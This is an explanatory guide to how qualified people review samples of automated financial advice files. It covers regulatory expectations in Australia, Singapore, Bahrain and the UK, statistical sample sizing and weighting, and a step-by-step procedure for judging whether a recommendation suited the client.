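# Human file review of automated financial advice: sampling, reviewer judgement and tick-box compliance

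## What file review of automated advice is and what regulators ask for

Automated advice, also called digital advice or robo-advice, is personal financial advice that software produces with no human adviser directly involved. A client answers questions on a website or app, and the software returns a recommendation, such as a mix of funds to buy or a debt to pay off first. In a file review, a qualified person reads the record of one client's case, normally after the client has received the advice, and judges whether the advice was right for that client. Reviewers usually read only a sample of cases.

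The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) distinguished personal advice from general advice and factual information in Regulatory Guide 255, *Providing digital financial product advice to retail clients* (2016). A website that lists the features of funds gives factual information and needs no licence. An app that recommends funds without asking about its users gives general advice. Advice is personal if the provider has considered at least one of the client's objectives, financial situation and needs, or if a reasonable person might expect the provider to have done so.

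Personal advice is suitable if it fits the client's objectives, finances, knowledge and capacity for loss, which is how much the client could lose without serious damage to their way of life. Australian lawyers describe much the same test differently, saying that the provider must act in the client's best interests and the advice must be appropriate.

### From questionnaire to recommendation

One of ASIC's worked examples follows a client with $7,500 in savings who finds an online tool that builds portfolios of exchange-traded funds (funds that hold a basket of investments and trade like shares). The tool first explains that it advises only on the portfolio, not on whether the client should use the money to pay off debt or keep it as a cash reserve. The client accepts that limit, then answers questions about their circumstances. Singapore's services start in much the same way. Hamblin (2018),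 in *MAS issues guidelines for providers of digital advisory services*, describes a client who enters an amount and then answers questions about risk tolerance, objectives and time horizon.

The tool should then filter out people for whom its advice would be wrong. If it doesn't cover mortgages, ASIC expects a prompt that tells clients so and lets them say whether they want mortgage advice. Those who do should leave the tool. The firm also needs to deal with contradictory answers, either by pointing out the contradiction and letting the client change an answer, by contacting the client, or by turning the client away. ASIC adds that it is more likely to scrutinise a tool that advises everybody, which seems fair because a filter that never excludes anyone is probably not working.

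The software then turns the client's answers into a recommendation. In the older design, it follows decision rules written by programmers. Each answer earns points or sends the client down one branch of a tree, and every endpoint has a portfolio attached, so two clients with identical answers get identical advice. A newer design uses a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text that composes its output afresh each time. It can handle a client who explains in their own words that they may have to support a parent next year, but it is less predictable. In *AI and the future of retail financial services*, a review commissioned by the board of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Mills (2026) warns that such models may answer similar questions differently when the prompt, context or settings vary, and that their output can be plausible but wrong. A firm can combine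 the designs, for example by using rules to choose the portfolio and a language model to write the explanation.

Last, the client receives a document, which in Australia is a Statement of Advice. ASIC considers it good practice to have the client confirm that their details are accurate and up to date before the software generates the document. People sometimes change a number in these tools to see what happens, and without that confirmation it can be hard to tell which set of answers the advice was meant for.

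### The advice file, and what changed when the adviser was software

An advice file is the record of one such case: the client's answers, the system's inputs and version, the recommendation, the reasons given and the documents sent. Australian firms must keep, for seven years, records that show how they met the best interests duty. ASIC also expects them to be able to trace changes to the algorithm over the past seven years, for instance by storing each version. The version matters to a reviewer because a recommendation from March may have come from rules that the firm replaced in May.

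Firms with human advisers were reviewing samples of each adviser's files long before robo-advice existed. Since 2016, financial advisers in Singapore have generally had to maintain an independent sales audit unit that samples transactions after the sale and assesses the quality of the service, according to Mondaq's *MAS publishes response to feedback received on enhancing pre and post transaction*. ASIC deliberately extended file review to software. It holds that the law is technology-neutral, so the same obligations apply whether a person or a program produces the advice, and it describes its expectation of sample reviews as consistent with what it expects of traditional firms.

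The files differ, though. A human adviser's file has meeting notes, often poor ones, but the reviewer can ring the adviser and ask what the client meant. With an automated file there is no adviser to ring, but the file should hold the client's exact answers. If the software follows fixed rules, the reviewer can also run the case again and get the same recommendation. A language model may produce something different on a second run, so the file has to include the text the client received, the model version and the instructions in force that day. Mills treats this as a problem of fairness, because a firm may have to show why it treated one customer differently from another, and it can't do that if nobody can reconstruct the basis for the answer.

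Australian advisers need a degree or equivalent, an exam and a professional year to give most kinds of personal advice. ASIC accepts that these standards cannot apply to an algorithm. It instead asks firms to have at least one responsible manager who meets them, someone who understands the rationale, risks and rules behind the algorithm, and someone with the skills to review the advice thoroughly. These can be different people. In a small firm, the file reviewer could easily be the only person with an adviser's training who looks at what an individual client was told.

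### Regulatory Guide 255 on sample review

The expectations about review take up four short paragraphs, 255.109 to 255.112.

The first paragraph says ASIC expects firms to monitor and test the quality of their automated advice regularly by having a "suitably qualified individual" review a sample for compliance with the law. The second, which is the one people quote, says review should not be a "tick-a-box" exercise. Reviewers should assess all the information and use their own judgement to form a view on the quality of the advice, and they may need to look at additional information. So a reviewer who only confirms that the questionnaire is complete and that the Statement of Advice went out on time has not done the review ASIC describes.

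Third, ASIC wants frequent reviews when a service is new and closer scrutiny whenever the firm changes the algorithm. It also suggests running test scenarios after a change, and says reviews should be both periodic and random. This timing suits software because one edit to a rule can change the advice for thousands of clients overnight, whereas a human adviser's habits may drift over years. Files from before the edit cannot show its effects.

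In the fourth paragraph, ASIC says the nature and extent of the checks will depend on the nature, scale and complexity of the advice. It gives no percentage, minimum number of files or interval between reviews, so a firm that reads 20 files a year and a firm that reads 2,000 can both claim to follow the guide. ASIC may ask an applicant for a licence to provide personal advice what level of human review it plans, but the applicant has to propose the number and defend it.

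ASIC uses "must" only for duties under the law itself, and "expect" and "should" for ways in which a firm would generally comply. The four paragraphs on sample review use only the second kind of wording, so a firm may comply in another way, though ignoring an expectation makes further inquiry more likely.

The guide appears to be current: ASIC still offers it for download on its website. ASIC made small updates in June 2021 and March 2022, and neither touched the paragraphs on sampling and judgement, which therefore stand as ASIC wrote them in August 2016, for tools built on decision trees. Most of the text survives the move to language models quite well. The weak spot is probably the phrase about a change to an algorithm. With decision rules, a change is an event that the firm causes and can date. With a language model rented from a supplier, a new model version or a reworded instruction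 can shift the advice too, and a firm that only counts edits to its own code would miss the moment when ASIC wants it to look harder. (ASIC's separate expectations on suspending a faulty algorithm and compensating clients come into play only after a review has found something.)

### Singapore, Bahrain and the United Kingdom

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) issued its final guidelines for digital advisers in October 2018, after a public consultation. Fintech News Singapore's *MAS issues guidelines to facilitate provision of digital advisory services* reports that their main purpose was to clarify how existing rules apply to these services, with some changes to licensing. The board and senior managers are ultimately responsible, and firms need people with the expertise to develop and review the methodology behind the algorithms. WealthBriefingAsia describes MAS as especially keen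 on "back-testing", which means feeding hypothetical answers into the tool to see whether the resulting risk profiles match the firm's own method. Singapore's sales audit units have a duty to sample real transactions, but it comes from the rules for human representatives. A digital adviser would need to check MAS's own text and the terms of its licence to find out whether that duty applies to it.

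In its *Algorithm Governance* rules, the Central Bank of Bahrain (2019) requires firms that offer digital advice to perform compliance checks on the quality of the advice, and these checks "must include post-transaction sample testing". Several other items on the same list match ASIC's 2016 guide almost word for word, so the drafters seem to have worked from it. Some of the Bahraini requirements are stricter, however. The central bank mandates sample testing, whereas ASIC expects it. Bahraini firms must also have controls that suspend the advice when a client's answers to the risk questions conflict, whereas ASIC would let the client correct contradictory answers.

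If read literally, "post-transaction" covers only clients who acted on the advice. The sample would leave out a client whom the software wrongly told to leave their money where it was, because that client made no transaction. ASIC's wording, a sample of the advice provided, covers these cases too.

*Testing and Updating Algorithms* (Central Bank of Bahrain, 2019) also requires back-testing, but defines it differently from Singapore, as an estimate of how a strategy would have performed over a past period. Firms must repeat the test at intervals and whenever they change the tool. Neither country's back-test involves reading what a real client said about their life and judging whether the recommendation made sense. A firm can therefore pass both and still have given poor advice to a client whose circumstances its test cases didn't include.

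In the United Kingdom, the FCA's suitability rules apply to automated services as they do to human advisers. The FCA examined such services against these rules in 2018 and found shortcomings. It has taken the same approach in its recent statements on AI. According to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*, the firm and its senior managers are responsible for compliance whether they built the system or bought it, and they should be able to show that they understand how much autonomy it has. A British firm therefore has to be able to demonstrate that its advice is suitable, traditionally through file review, but it has a good deal of freedom in how it does so.

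### Reviewing afterwards and approving beforehand

People often call both file review and case-by-case approval "human oversight", but they protect clients in different ways. In file review, a person reads some of the advice after it has gone out, whereas in case-by-case approval, a person reads and approves every recommendation before the client receives it.

A hypothetical firm that issues 20,000 pieces of advice a year handles 80 cases on each of its 250 working days. If each case takes half an hour to read properly, approving every one before the advice goes out takes 40 hours of reading a day, which is full-time work for five to six people. Reviewing one file in a hundred afterwards means reading 200 files, which takes 100 hours over the whole year. However, 19,800 clients then get advice that no person has read, and the other 200 get theirs before a reviewer reads it. The review can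 protect the 19,800 only through what the sample shows about their advice.

Mills offers a scale for placing the two, with five levels of AI autonomy, each named after the role left to the human. The right-hand column below applies the levels to an advice firm, using examples that are not from Mills.

| Level | Human's role | Division of work | In an advice firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The AI helps on demand | An adviser has a tool summarise a fund's terms |
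| 2 | Collaborator | Human and AI plan and act together | Adviser and tool draft a recommendation between them |
| 3 | Consultant | The AI leads and the human gives guidance | The tool drafts the plan and the adviser supplies preferences |
| 4 | Approver | The AI acts and the human signs off key steps | A person approves each recommendation before it goes out |
| 5 | Observer | The AI executes and the human monitors | The software issues advice and a person reviews a sample later |

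Approval is level 4 and file review is level 5. The scale describes the human's role, not the software's sophistication. A decision tree from 2016 has almost no autonomy in choosing its method, but if it sends out advice unattended, the firm's staff are observers. The client may still decide whether to follow the recommendation, and so may be an approver even when everyone at the firm is an observer. A firm can therefore truthfully say that "a human makes the final decision" and mean only the client, who came for advice because they found the decision hard.

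Level 4 is probably safer for a high-value or irreversible step. Mills expects firms to match the degree of control to the risk, with more automation where a task is routine and easy to reverse. But Mills also warns that oversight weakens when reviewers have too much to read, lack the right information or trust the model too readily, and having to make 80 approvals a day is likely to weaken it. If a qualified person decides on every recommendation, a human adviser is also arguably directly involved, and the firm may be running what ASIC calls a combined or hybrid model.

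### Chatbots have no file reviewer

None of this applies when someone asks a general-purpose chatbot what to do with an inheritance. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, told a parliamentary committee in October 2026 that tools giving general information rather than an individualised recommendation are currently outside regulation altogether. The company behind such a tool has no duty to keep an advice file or have a qualified person read one, and nobody is obliged to trace the other people who received a bad answer.

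Only 40% of consumers recognise that they have no recourse after acting on financial advice from tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, according to an FCA figure reported in The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). Mills reports that around 26% of UK consumers trust such tools for financial advice. The survey behind the review, the FCA's *AI consumer research*, covered 5,026 people in April 2026. Four in five less-experienced investors aged 18 to 40 have used AI to help them invest.

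According to The Paypers, the FCA says a company cannot avoid the need for authorisation by calling itself a technology provider, but concedes that the question gets complex where a language model relies on personalised context. A chatbot that remembers a user's salary, debts and children is therefore hard to classify. For now, chatbot users don't get the file review that clients of regulated firms do.

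### How much UK firms leave to AI agents

The best recent figures on how far firms have moved towards level 5 come from a joint survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, published on 26 October as *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). It asked about AI agents, which are systems that can take steps towards a goal rather than only answer a question. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) gives the main results. Of the firms that answered the full questionnaire, 80% had deployed agents, and 80% used them to support human decisions. In the same group, 46% had agents that carry out actions within predefined rules, 22% had agents that need human approval for certain actions, and only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. The categories overlap because one firm can run several kinds of agent.

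Client-facing uses were rarer. Sixteen per cent used agents for automated customer communications, and no more than 9% used them, or planned to within the coming year, to approve customer outcomes, execute trades or initiate payments.

The survey had 196 respondents, but only 105 completed the full version with the questions on agents, so the 2% is about two firms. Legal 500 stress that the results describe the participating firms and not the whole sector, and that the mix of respondents and the scope of the questions have changed since 2024. Large firms also weigh heavily in some of the counts. According to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), ten respondents accounted for 43% of all reported AI systems. AI agents are also not the same thing as automated advice. An agent that writes code for a bank's programmers counts towards the 80%. A robo-adviser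 that has advised clients without a human since 2016 may not count at all, because it runs on fixed rules.

So the survey cannot show how much advice reaches UK clients without a person checking it first. Its findings on controls are more useful to anyone who runs file reviews. DIGIT report that 94% of full-survey respondents had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring and only around half reported periodic reviews of their systems.

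## Choosing which files to review and how many

ASIC lets each firm decide how many files to review, so the firm must be ready to defend its number. Auditors have the same problem, because they also draw conclusions about thousands of records from reading a few. Australia's Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (AUASB) sets out their method in *Auditing Standard ASA 530* (2021), and British auditors follow nearly the same text in the FRC's *ISA (UK) 530* (2025). *AS 2315*, from the PCAOB, the US regulator of company audits, adds some useful numbers. None of these standards binds an advice firm. Their method works well for advice files, but the sample sizes they use are often unsuitable.

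All the calculations below assume a reviewer who recognises every fault in every file. Real reviewers miss some, so real detection rates are lower.

### Which cases to draw from

A sample supports conclusions only about the list it came from, which auditors call the population. The invented firm would naturally sample from its 20,000 pieces of advice a year. Suppose the tool also filtered out 4,000 people before advising them, and another 9,000 gave up partway through the questions. These people have no Statement of Advice, so a reviewer who samples from the Statements will never see them.

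The PCAOB describes the same problem in company accounts. An auditor can't find missing sales by sampling the recorded ones, and has to start from a source that includes unrecorded sales, such as shipping documents. For an advice tool, the equivalent source is the log of everyone who started the questionnaire.

Filtered-out cases show whether the tool turns away people it could have helped. Abandoned sessions may reveal more. Someone might enter $9,000 of credit card debt, see a warning, leave, and come back the next day and omit the debt. The advice file from the second session would look sound, and a reviewer would only learn that it rested on a false answer by seeing the abandoned session. Reviewers should sample both groups separately from the advised clients, because there is no recommendation to judge. This goes beyond ASIC's guide, which asks only for a sample of the advice itself.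 A few dozen sessions a year from each group would be a reasonable start.

The list must also be complete, and AUASB requires auditors to gather evidence that it is. If the invented firm's email system sent 20,000 Statements of Advice and the archive holds 19,640 files, the missing 360 may well share a cause, such as a week when the storage failed or a particular version of the software. If a reviewer draws a file that nobody can find, the AUASB rule is to count it as a failure unless the reviewer can use another suitable test. Auditors may draw a replacement only when the test doesn't apply to the item, as with a properly voided cheque. An advice firm could therefore fairly replace a staff member's test run, but not a client's lost file.

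### What the sample has to answer

Firms usually want to know either what share of clients got unsuitable advice or whether a particular rule has gone wrong for anyone. One faulty file is enough to detect a fault, but the sample it came from can still give a poor estimate of how common the fault is. Suppose reviewers at the invented firm read 200 random files and find unsuitable advice in 10. The best estimate is 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 2.5% to 9%, or 500 to 1,800 clients. Halving the width of that range takes roughly four times as many files.

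The firm also needs to define a fault before reviewers start reading. AUASB wants the auditor to count all and only the conditions that matter to the purpose of the test. If nine of the 10 faulty files had a document sent late and one had the wrong portfolio, the "5% error rate" would be a very poor measure of suitability. The firm can record late documents too, but it should report them separately.

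Auditors then set a tolerable rate, the highest failure rate they would accept without changing their plans. PCAOB suggests 5% or less where the auditor wants to rely heavily on a control, and 10% or more where there is other evidence. These rates seem too loose for advice. An auditor might test whether someone approved each payment, and PCAOB points out that an unapproved payment can still be correct. But unsuitable advice is itself what the firm is trying to prevent, and at a 5% rate 1,000 of the invented firm's clients would receive it.

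### Random, stratified and risk-based samples

In a random sample, a number generator picks the files and every case has a known chance of selection. AUASB also accepts systematic selection, such as taking every hundredth case from a random starting point. It warns auditors to check that the interval doesn't match a pattern in the data. The invented firm handles 80 cases a day, so a reviewer who took every 80th case could read only advice from first thing in the morning.

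The calculations below don't work for files picked without a plan, which auditors call haphazard selection, because nobody knows how likely each file was to be picked. Reviewing a block of neighbouring files, such as all the cases from one Tuesday, is usually worse, because cases close together tend to resemble each other and differ from the rest.

To draw a stratified sample, the firm divides its cases into groups, called strata, and samples from each. With a rules-based tool, the branches of the algorithm are the natural strata. A language model has no such branches, so the firm might group cases by topic, type of client or model version.

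A risk-based sample consists of files that the firm thinks are more likely to be wrong, or more harmful if they are. These might be the files of clients who are close to retirement or have large debts, or files that an AI check has flagged. This usually finds more faults per hour of reading. A related method in the audit standards gives each dollar, rather than each file, an equal chance of selection, so large accounts come up more often. If a firm used this method to review advice, reviewers would rarely see the file of a client with $7,500 in savings, although losing half of those savings might hurt that client more than losing half would hurt a rich one.

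A change-triggered sample takes cases from just after the firm has altered a rule, a model or an instruction.

| Sample | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random | An error rate for all cases | Often misses faults in small groups |
| Stratified | A rate for each group and, with weighting, for all cases | Few files per group, so each group's rate is rough |
| Risk-based | That faults exist among the chosen files | No rate for the cases left out |
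| Change-triggered | Whether the new version is going wrong now | Covers only clients from a short period |

A risk-based sample alone gives no error rate for the whole book, however many files it contains. Suppose the invented firm classes 2,000 of its 20,000 cases as high-risk, reads 100 of them and finds 12 faulty. That suggests about 240 faulty cases in the high-risk group. The overall error rate is then 1.2% if all the other advice was sound and 12% if it was just as bad, and it could be higher still if the firm has misjudged where the risk lies. Under AUASB's rule, an auditor may project results only to the group the sample came from. ISCA, the Singapore accountancy institute, gives the example of an auditor who counts only the valuable items in a warehouse and ignores cheap ones that together make up much of the stock.

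Risk-based selection is still worth doing. The PCAOB expects auditors to use what they know about where errors are likely, and says sampling is especially useful where they have no such knowledge. An advice firm can do the same by dividing its reading time between the cases that worry it and a random sample of the rest.

### Weighting the strata

Suppose the invented firm also reads 100 random files from the 18,000 ordinary cases and finds one faulty. In total, 13 of the 200 files it has read are faulty, or 6.5%, but this is the wrong fault rate for the firm as a whole because half of those files came from a tenth of the cases.

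To correct it, the firm weights each faulty file by the number of cases it represents. A high-risk file represents 2,000 ÷ 100 = 20 cases, and an ordinary file represents 18,000 ÷ 100 = 180. The estimate is therefore (12 × 20) + (1 × 180) = 420 faulty cases, or 2.1% of the book. Under both audit standards, the auditor also projects each stratum separately and adds the results.

However, if reviewers had found two faulty ordinary files instead of one, the estimate would have risen to 600 cases, or 3%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the ordinary cases, where each file carries nine times the weight of a high-risk file. A firm that mainly wants an accurate estimate of the overall rate should therefore review fewer high-risk files and more ordinary ones. If it reviews no ordinary files, weighting can't help, because it has no results from those cases to weight.

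### How many files it takes to find a fault

Let p be the share of cases with a certain fault, and n the number of files in a random sample. One randomly drawn file is free of the fault with probability 1 − p. Two files are both free of it with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), and all n files with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that the sample contains at least one faulty file is everything else:

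1 − (1 − p)^n

If a fault affects 0.5% of the invented firm's cases, or 100 clients, a sample of 200 files has about a 37% chance of containing none of them (0.995^200). The reviewer would therefore spend a hundred hours reading for about a 63% chance of finding the fault.

Rearranging the formula gives the number of files needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one case. The reading times assume half an hour per file.

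| Share of cases with the fault | Clients affected out of 20,000 | Files needed | Hours of reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,000 | 29 | 15 |
| 5% | 1,000 | 59 | 30 |
| 1% | 200 | 299 | 150 |
| 0.5% | 100 | 598 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 20 | 2,995 | 1,498 |

(The formula treats each draw as independent. In the last row the sample is a sizeable part of the book, and about 2,800 files would in fact do.)

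Reviewers can find common faults quickly, but as faults get rarer, sampling alone soon takes too much time. Reliably finding a fault that harms 20 people at this firm would take one reviewer most of a working year.

When reviewers find no faults in a sample of n files, the firm can still put an upper limit on the fault rate. The 95% upper limit is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. This limit is the fault rate p at which a sample of n files would contain no faults 5% of the time, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

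For 200 clean files, the limit is 1.5%, or 300 clients. After a perfect year of reviews, the invented firm can therefore claim only that it has probably given faulty advice to no more than about 300 people. A board that hears only "We reviewed 200 files and found no errors" could easily be misled, because that sounds much better.

The PCAOB's example fits the rule. With a tolerable rate of 5% and no failures in 60 items, an auditor may conclude that the risk of a true rate above 5% is acceptably low, and 3/60 is exactly 5%. With two or more failures, the auditor may have to conclude that the risk is too high. Two in 60 is only 3.3%, but if the true rate were 5%, a sample of 60 would contain two failures or fewer about 42% of the time, so the result does little to rule out a 5% rate. The limit rises quickly as faults appear, to about 4.7/n with one fault in n files and 6.3/n with two.

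Some firms prefer to set the number of files by professional judgement. The audit standards allow this, but according to the PCAOB, a properly applied judgement-based sample will ordinarily be at least as large as an efficient statistical one.

### Ten files from each of 20 branches

Now suppose the invented firm's algorithm has 20 branches and reviewers draw 10 files from each. The total is still 200, and whether the new design helps depends on where the fault is.

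If the 100 faulty cases are spread evenly, so that 0.5% of every branch is wrong, the chance of finding at least one is still about 63%. But the same 100 cases might instead make up one entire branch, such as self-employed clients within five years of retirement, because the rule at the end of that branch is wrong. A simple random sample then contains one file from the branch on average, and none 37% of the time. The stratified sample always contains 10, all faulty, so the reviewer is certain to find the fault and can see that it runs through the whole branch, which points to a bad rule.

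This gain depends on the branch being small. If each of the 20 branches had 1,000 cases, a random sample of 200 would contain about 10 files from each anyway, and only about one such sample in 28,500 would miss a fault affecting every case in one branch. Stratifying by branch mainly protects clients in rarely used branches, where a programmer's mistake could also go unnoticed for longest.

Ten files are much less use against a fault that affects only part of a branch. If half the clients in the branch get wrong advice, 10 files find it 99.9% of the time. At one client in ten, the figure drops to 65%, and at one in a hundred to 10%. Ten clean files therefore don't clear a branch, since up to 26% of its cases could still be faulty. (The rule of three gives 30% here, because it is only rough for very small samples.)

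Weighting matters here too, because the raw fault rate can overstate the problem. If the only faults are in the 100-case branch, reviewers find 10 faulty files out of 200, a raw rate of 5%. But each of those files represents 10 clients, so the weighted estimate is 100 cases, or 0.5%, a tenth of the raw rate.

The strata also have to match the way the software might fail. For example, an out-of-date tax threshold in a calculation that every branch uses might affect all clients over 60, and dividing the files by branch would not make the sample more likely to include those clients.

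### Why a fixed percentage is a poor rule

Many people's first instinct is to review a fixed share of cases, such as 1% or 10%. But the number of cases the firm handles appears nowhere in 1 − (1 − p)^n. AUASB likewise says that the size of a large population has little, if any, effect on the sample size an auditor needs. Three invented firms that each review 1% of their cases end up with very different protection:

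| Cases a year | Files reviewed | Chance of finding a 1% fault | Upper limit if all files are clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 10% | 26% |
| 20,000 | 200 | 87% | 1.5% |
| 400,000 | 4,000 | almost 100% | 0.08% |

The smallest firm learns almost nothing, although its rule sounds as strict as the others'. The largest firm may well be reading more random files than it needs, and could use some of that time to review small branches or recent changes.

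Regulators elsewhere do set fixed sample sizes. A US fuel regulation, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Representative samples*, requires 29 items from any population of 66 or more. That number is based on 95% confidence, no expected errors and a tolerable error rate of 10%, as in the first row of the earlier table. For populations of 25 or fewer, the regulation requires 19 items, or all of them if there are fewer than 19. Similarly, at a branch with a dozen clients, the reviewer may as well read every file.

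Percentages still seem to be common in the UK. A commentator at BareRock, which insures advice firms, wrote in Financial Reporter that firms have often sent 10% to 20% of their cases to outside checkers. This is one insurer's experience, not a survey, and the article is mainly about human advisers' files. For a firm with 500 cases a year, 10% is a modest sample of 50 files. If all 50 are clean, the upper limit on the share of faulty files is about 6%. For the invented firm, 10% would be 2,000 files and 1,000 hours of review.

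The same commentator wants firms to keep that volume but focus on the advice most likely to go wrong, such as advice on new products, rather than annual reviews and top-ups. This is a sensible way to find bad advice, but a firm that reads no top-ups will have no error rate for its whole book and won't notice if the software starts getting top-ups wrong. Reviewing even a few dozen randomly chosen low-risk files would help with both problems.

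The percentage sampled does determine how many clients receive faulty advice before a reviewer draws one of their files. If a firm samples 1% of cases as they come in, each faulty case has a one in a hundred chance of selection, so on average the hundredth faulty case is the first that a reviewer reads. At 10%, it would be the tenth. This holds whether the fault is rare or common. A large firm that samples 1% can measure its error rate very precisely and still give faulty advice to a hundred clients, on average, before it notices a new fault.

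### When to draw the files

Those hundred cases can take anywhere from a day to several months to build up. A fault that affects every client of the invented firm reaches 80 clients a day, so the reviewer should draw a faulty file early on the second day. A fault in a branch with 1,000 cases a year reaches four clients a day, so the average wait is 25 working days. Both figures assume that someone reads the files at once. If reviewers save them for a quarterly session, clients may receive the bad advice for up to three months longer.

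Extra reviews are useful after a change because routine sampling is slow. A sample of 200 files a year is 0.8 per working day, so after a new rule goes live it would take 75 working days to collect 60 files produced under it. By then the firm would have advised 6,000 people. If reviewers instead take 60 files from the first day under the new rule, reading them takes about 30 hours. If all 60 are free of faults, the fault rate among that day's clients is probably below 5%, and reviewing more files can lower that limit.

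A change-triggered sample can't replace the random one, however. Clients who use the tool just after a change may be unusual. For instance, if the firm changed the rule at the end of the tax year, many of them may have come to make a last-minute contribution. PCAOB says auditors should ideally use a method that can select items from the whole audit period. For an advice firm, that means spreading the random sample over the year and separating the results by software version before drawing conclusions. If the invented firm replaced its model on 1 October, only about 50 of the year's 200 random files would come from the new one. Even if all 200 were clean, the upper limit for the new model would be about 6%, not 1.5%.

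ASIC wants reviews to be random as well as periodic. Surprise matters with human advisers because an adviser who knows the date can tidy up the files beforehand. Software can't do that, but the staff who assemble the files for review might.

### Singapore's balanced scorecard

Singapore's duty to sample human advisers' sales is part of MAS's balanced scorecard. CCS's *Advice to MAS on Balanced Scorecard Framework* (2016) says the scorecard is meant to align advisers' interests with their customers'. According to Waystone's *Financial Advisors*, a consultancy's summary, the scorecard measures how well advisers understand the client's needs, whether their recommendations are suitable, whether they disclose enough, and whether they behave professionally and ethically.

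For each sampled transaction, the independent sales audit unit reads the documents or surveys the client by phone, in person or in writing. It then sorts each failing into one of two categories. Each representative's quarterly grade, from A to E, depends on the number and category of failings. A grade below A leads to measures such as closer supervision, more checks and less commission, and the grade carries over if the representative changes employer. The unit can be part of the compliance department or an outside company, but it must not supervise the people it audits.

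MAS also proposed a fixed minimum, under which the sales audit unit would review at least 10% of transactions with clients who were 62 or older, not proficient in English, or without basic school qualifications (Rahmat Lim, *MAS consults on enhancements to pre- and post-transaction safeguards for retail clients*, 2021). According to Mondaq, MAS decided in August 2023 not to go ahead with this minimum but said it would keep the need for one under review. MAS had also proposed that an independent panel review all recommendations to clients who meet two or more of these criteria. It gave that work to the sales audit unit instead, to be done after the sale, and planned to consult separately on how to sample these cases.

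MAS then revised the scope of the unit's checks in Notice FAA-N20, issued in March 2025 and effective from 29 December 2025 (Rahmat Lim, *MAS issues revised notices and guidelines to enhance pre- and post-transaction safeguards*, 2025). The checks now include recordings of the calls that firms make to vulnerable clients before a sale (Rajah & Tann, *Financial Advisers to Enhance Transaction Safeguards for Vulnerable Retail Clients*). Firms should take any minimum sample sizes from the notice.

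The unit has to grade every representative, so each one is a stratum in sampling terms, and the unit faces the same difficulty as a reviewer with 10 files per branch. Even if all 10 files reviewed in a quarter are clean, the representative could still be getting one case in four wrong. In automated advice, the nearest equivalent to a representative is a branch or a software version, which a firm could grade every quarter in much the same way.

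When MAS announced the stricter safeguards in 2023, it exempted digital advisers from checking and recording whether a client is vulnerable, reasoning that undue influence is much less likely when no salesperson is involved. That reasoning seems right for sales pressure, but a 70-year-old with weak English can also misread a question on a screen. If the firm doesn't ask about language or schooling in its online tool, it can't later sample these clients separately to check whether its advice suited them.

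## How to review one advice file

A reviewer reads an advice file to find out whether the advice was suitable, meaning that it fits the client. It is easier to check whether the file is compliant, meaning that it holds every document and records every step the rules require, and a busy reviewer may settle for that. A compliant file can still contain unsuitable advice, and gaps in a file don't necessarily mean the advice was bad.

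ASIC tells reviewers to use their judgement but doesn't set out a procedure. The FCA has published the spreadsheets its own staff use to assess files, with instructions. For a typical robo-adviser, the most useful are the *Instructions for Investment Advice Assessment Tool (IAAT)*, which cover investment advice given since January 2018, except advice on retirement income and on leaving a guaranteed pension. According to Regulation Tomorrow (2025), the FCA released the tool in June 2025 and its use is optional. The procedure below adapts those instructions to automated advice.

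1. Read the client's facts before the recommendation.
2. Note gaps and contradictions.
3. Write down what advice would fit this client.
4. Read the software's advice.
5. Compare it with realistic alternatives, including doing nothing.
6. Check costs, tax and product facts.
7. Ask whether the client is likely to be better off.
8. Test whether the stated reasons match the client's answers.
9. Look for outside information if the file lacks something important.
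10. Record a grade with reasons.

### Before reading the recommendation

The client's facts include their age, dependants, health, income, spending, savings and debts, as well as what they want the money for and when they need it. The FCA wants assessors to copy the client's objectives in the words and order used on the file. In an automated file those words often come from a menu ("grow my wealth"), so anything the client typed in their own words is probably a better guide to their objectives.

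The reviewer should distinguish the client's attitude to risk, meaning how they feel about losses, from their capacity for loss. A client with only two months' rent in the bank may be comfortable taking risks but can afford to lose very little.

The FCA accepts that a client with a modest income who leaves "other assets" blank may have none. But if the rest of the file suggests a lot of disposable income, the firm has probably failed to find out something it needed to know. The FCA also instructs assessors to check how any risk questionnaire scores non-committal answers and whether it resolves contradictory ones. A client who answers "neither agree nor disagree" to every question may be classed as a "balanced" investor without having expressed a view.

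The reviewer then writes two or three specific sentences on what advice would fit, such as "repay the loan, keep three months' spending in cash, invest the rest cheaply for ten years". Writing this before reading the software's recommendation makes the reviewer less likely to simply agree with it, a tendency called automation bias. If the software recommends something else, the reviewer has a reason to look harder, but the software may still be right.

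### Testing the recommendation

For many robo-adviser clients, doing nothing means leaving the money in a savings account. Other realistic alternatives are repaying debt, paying more into a workplace pension, or buying a similar fund for less. The FCA treats charges as unnecessary or excessive if a substantially identical product was available at a materially lower cost, or if the client pays twice for the same thing without good reason. Assessors also look for features the client doesn't need, exit fees the client is likely to trigger, and tax that a different recommendation would have avoided. The reviewer should take product facts from the provider's documents, using the version in force on the day of the advice, because a language model can generate a wrong fee that looks convincing.

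ASIC expects the firm to tell clients why the advice should leave them better off, and the reviewer can test that explanation with figures. The FCA asks whether the firm more likely than not failed to meet the suitability rules, and judges it by what a reasonably competent firm should have known at the time. So a fund's performance after the advice, such as a 20% fall the next month, does not by itself show whether the recommendation was good.

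The reviewer tests the reasons in the Statement of Advice by tracing each one back to something the client said. It also helps to look for client answers that should have affected the advice but appear in none of the reasons. If rules chose the portfolio and a language model wrote the explanation afterwards, the explanation may read well but have little to do with how the portfolio was chosen, so the reviewer needs the log of which rules fired.

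A signature or a ticked box is limited evidence that a firm complied. The FCA forbids its assessors to assume compliance solely because the client signed a statement that they understood or agreed.

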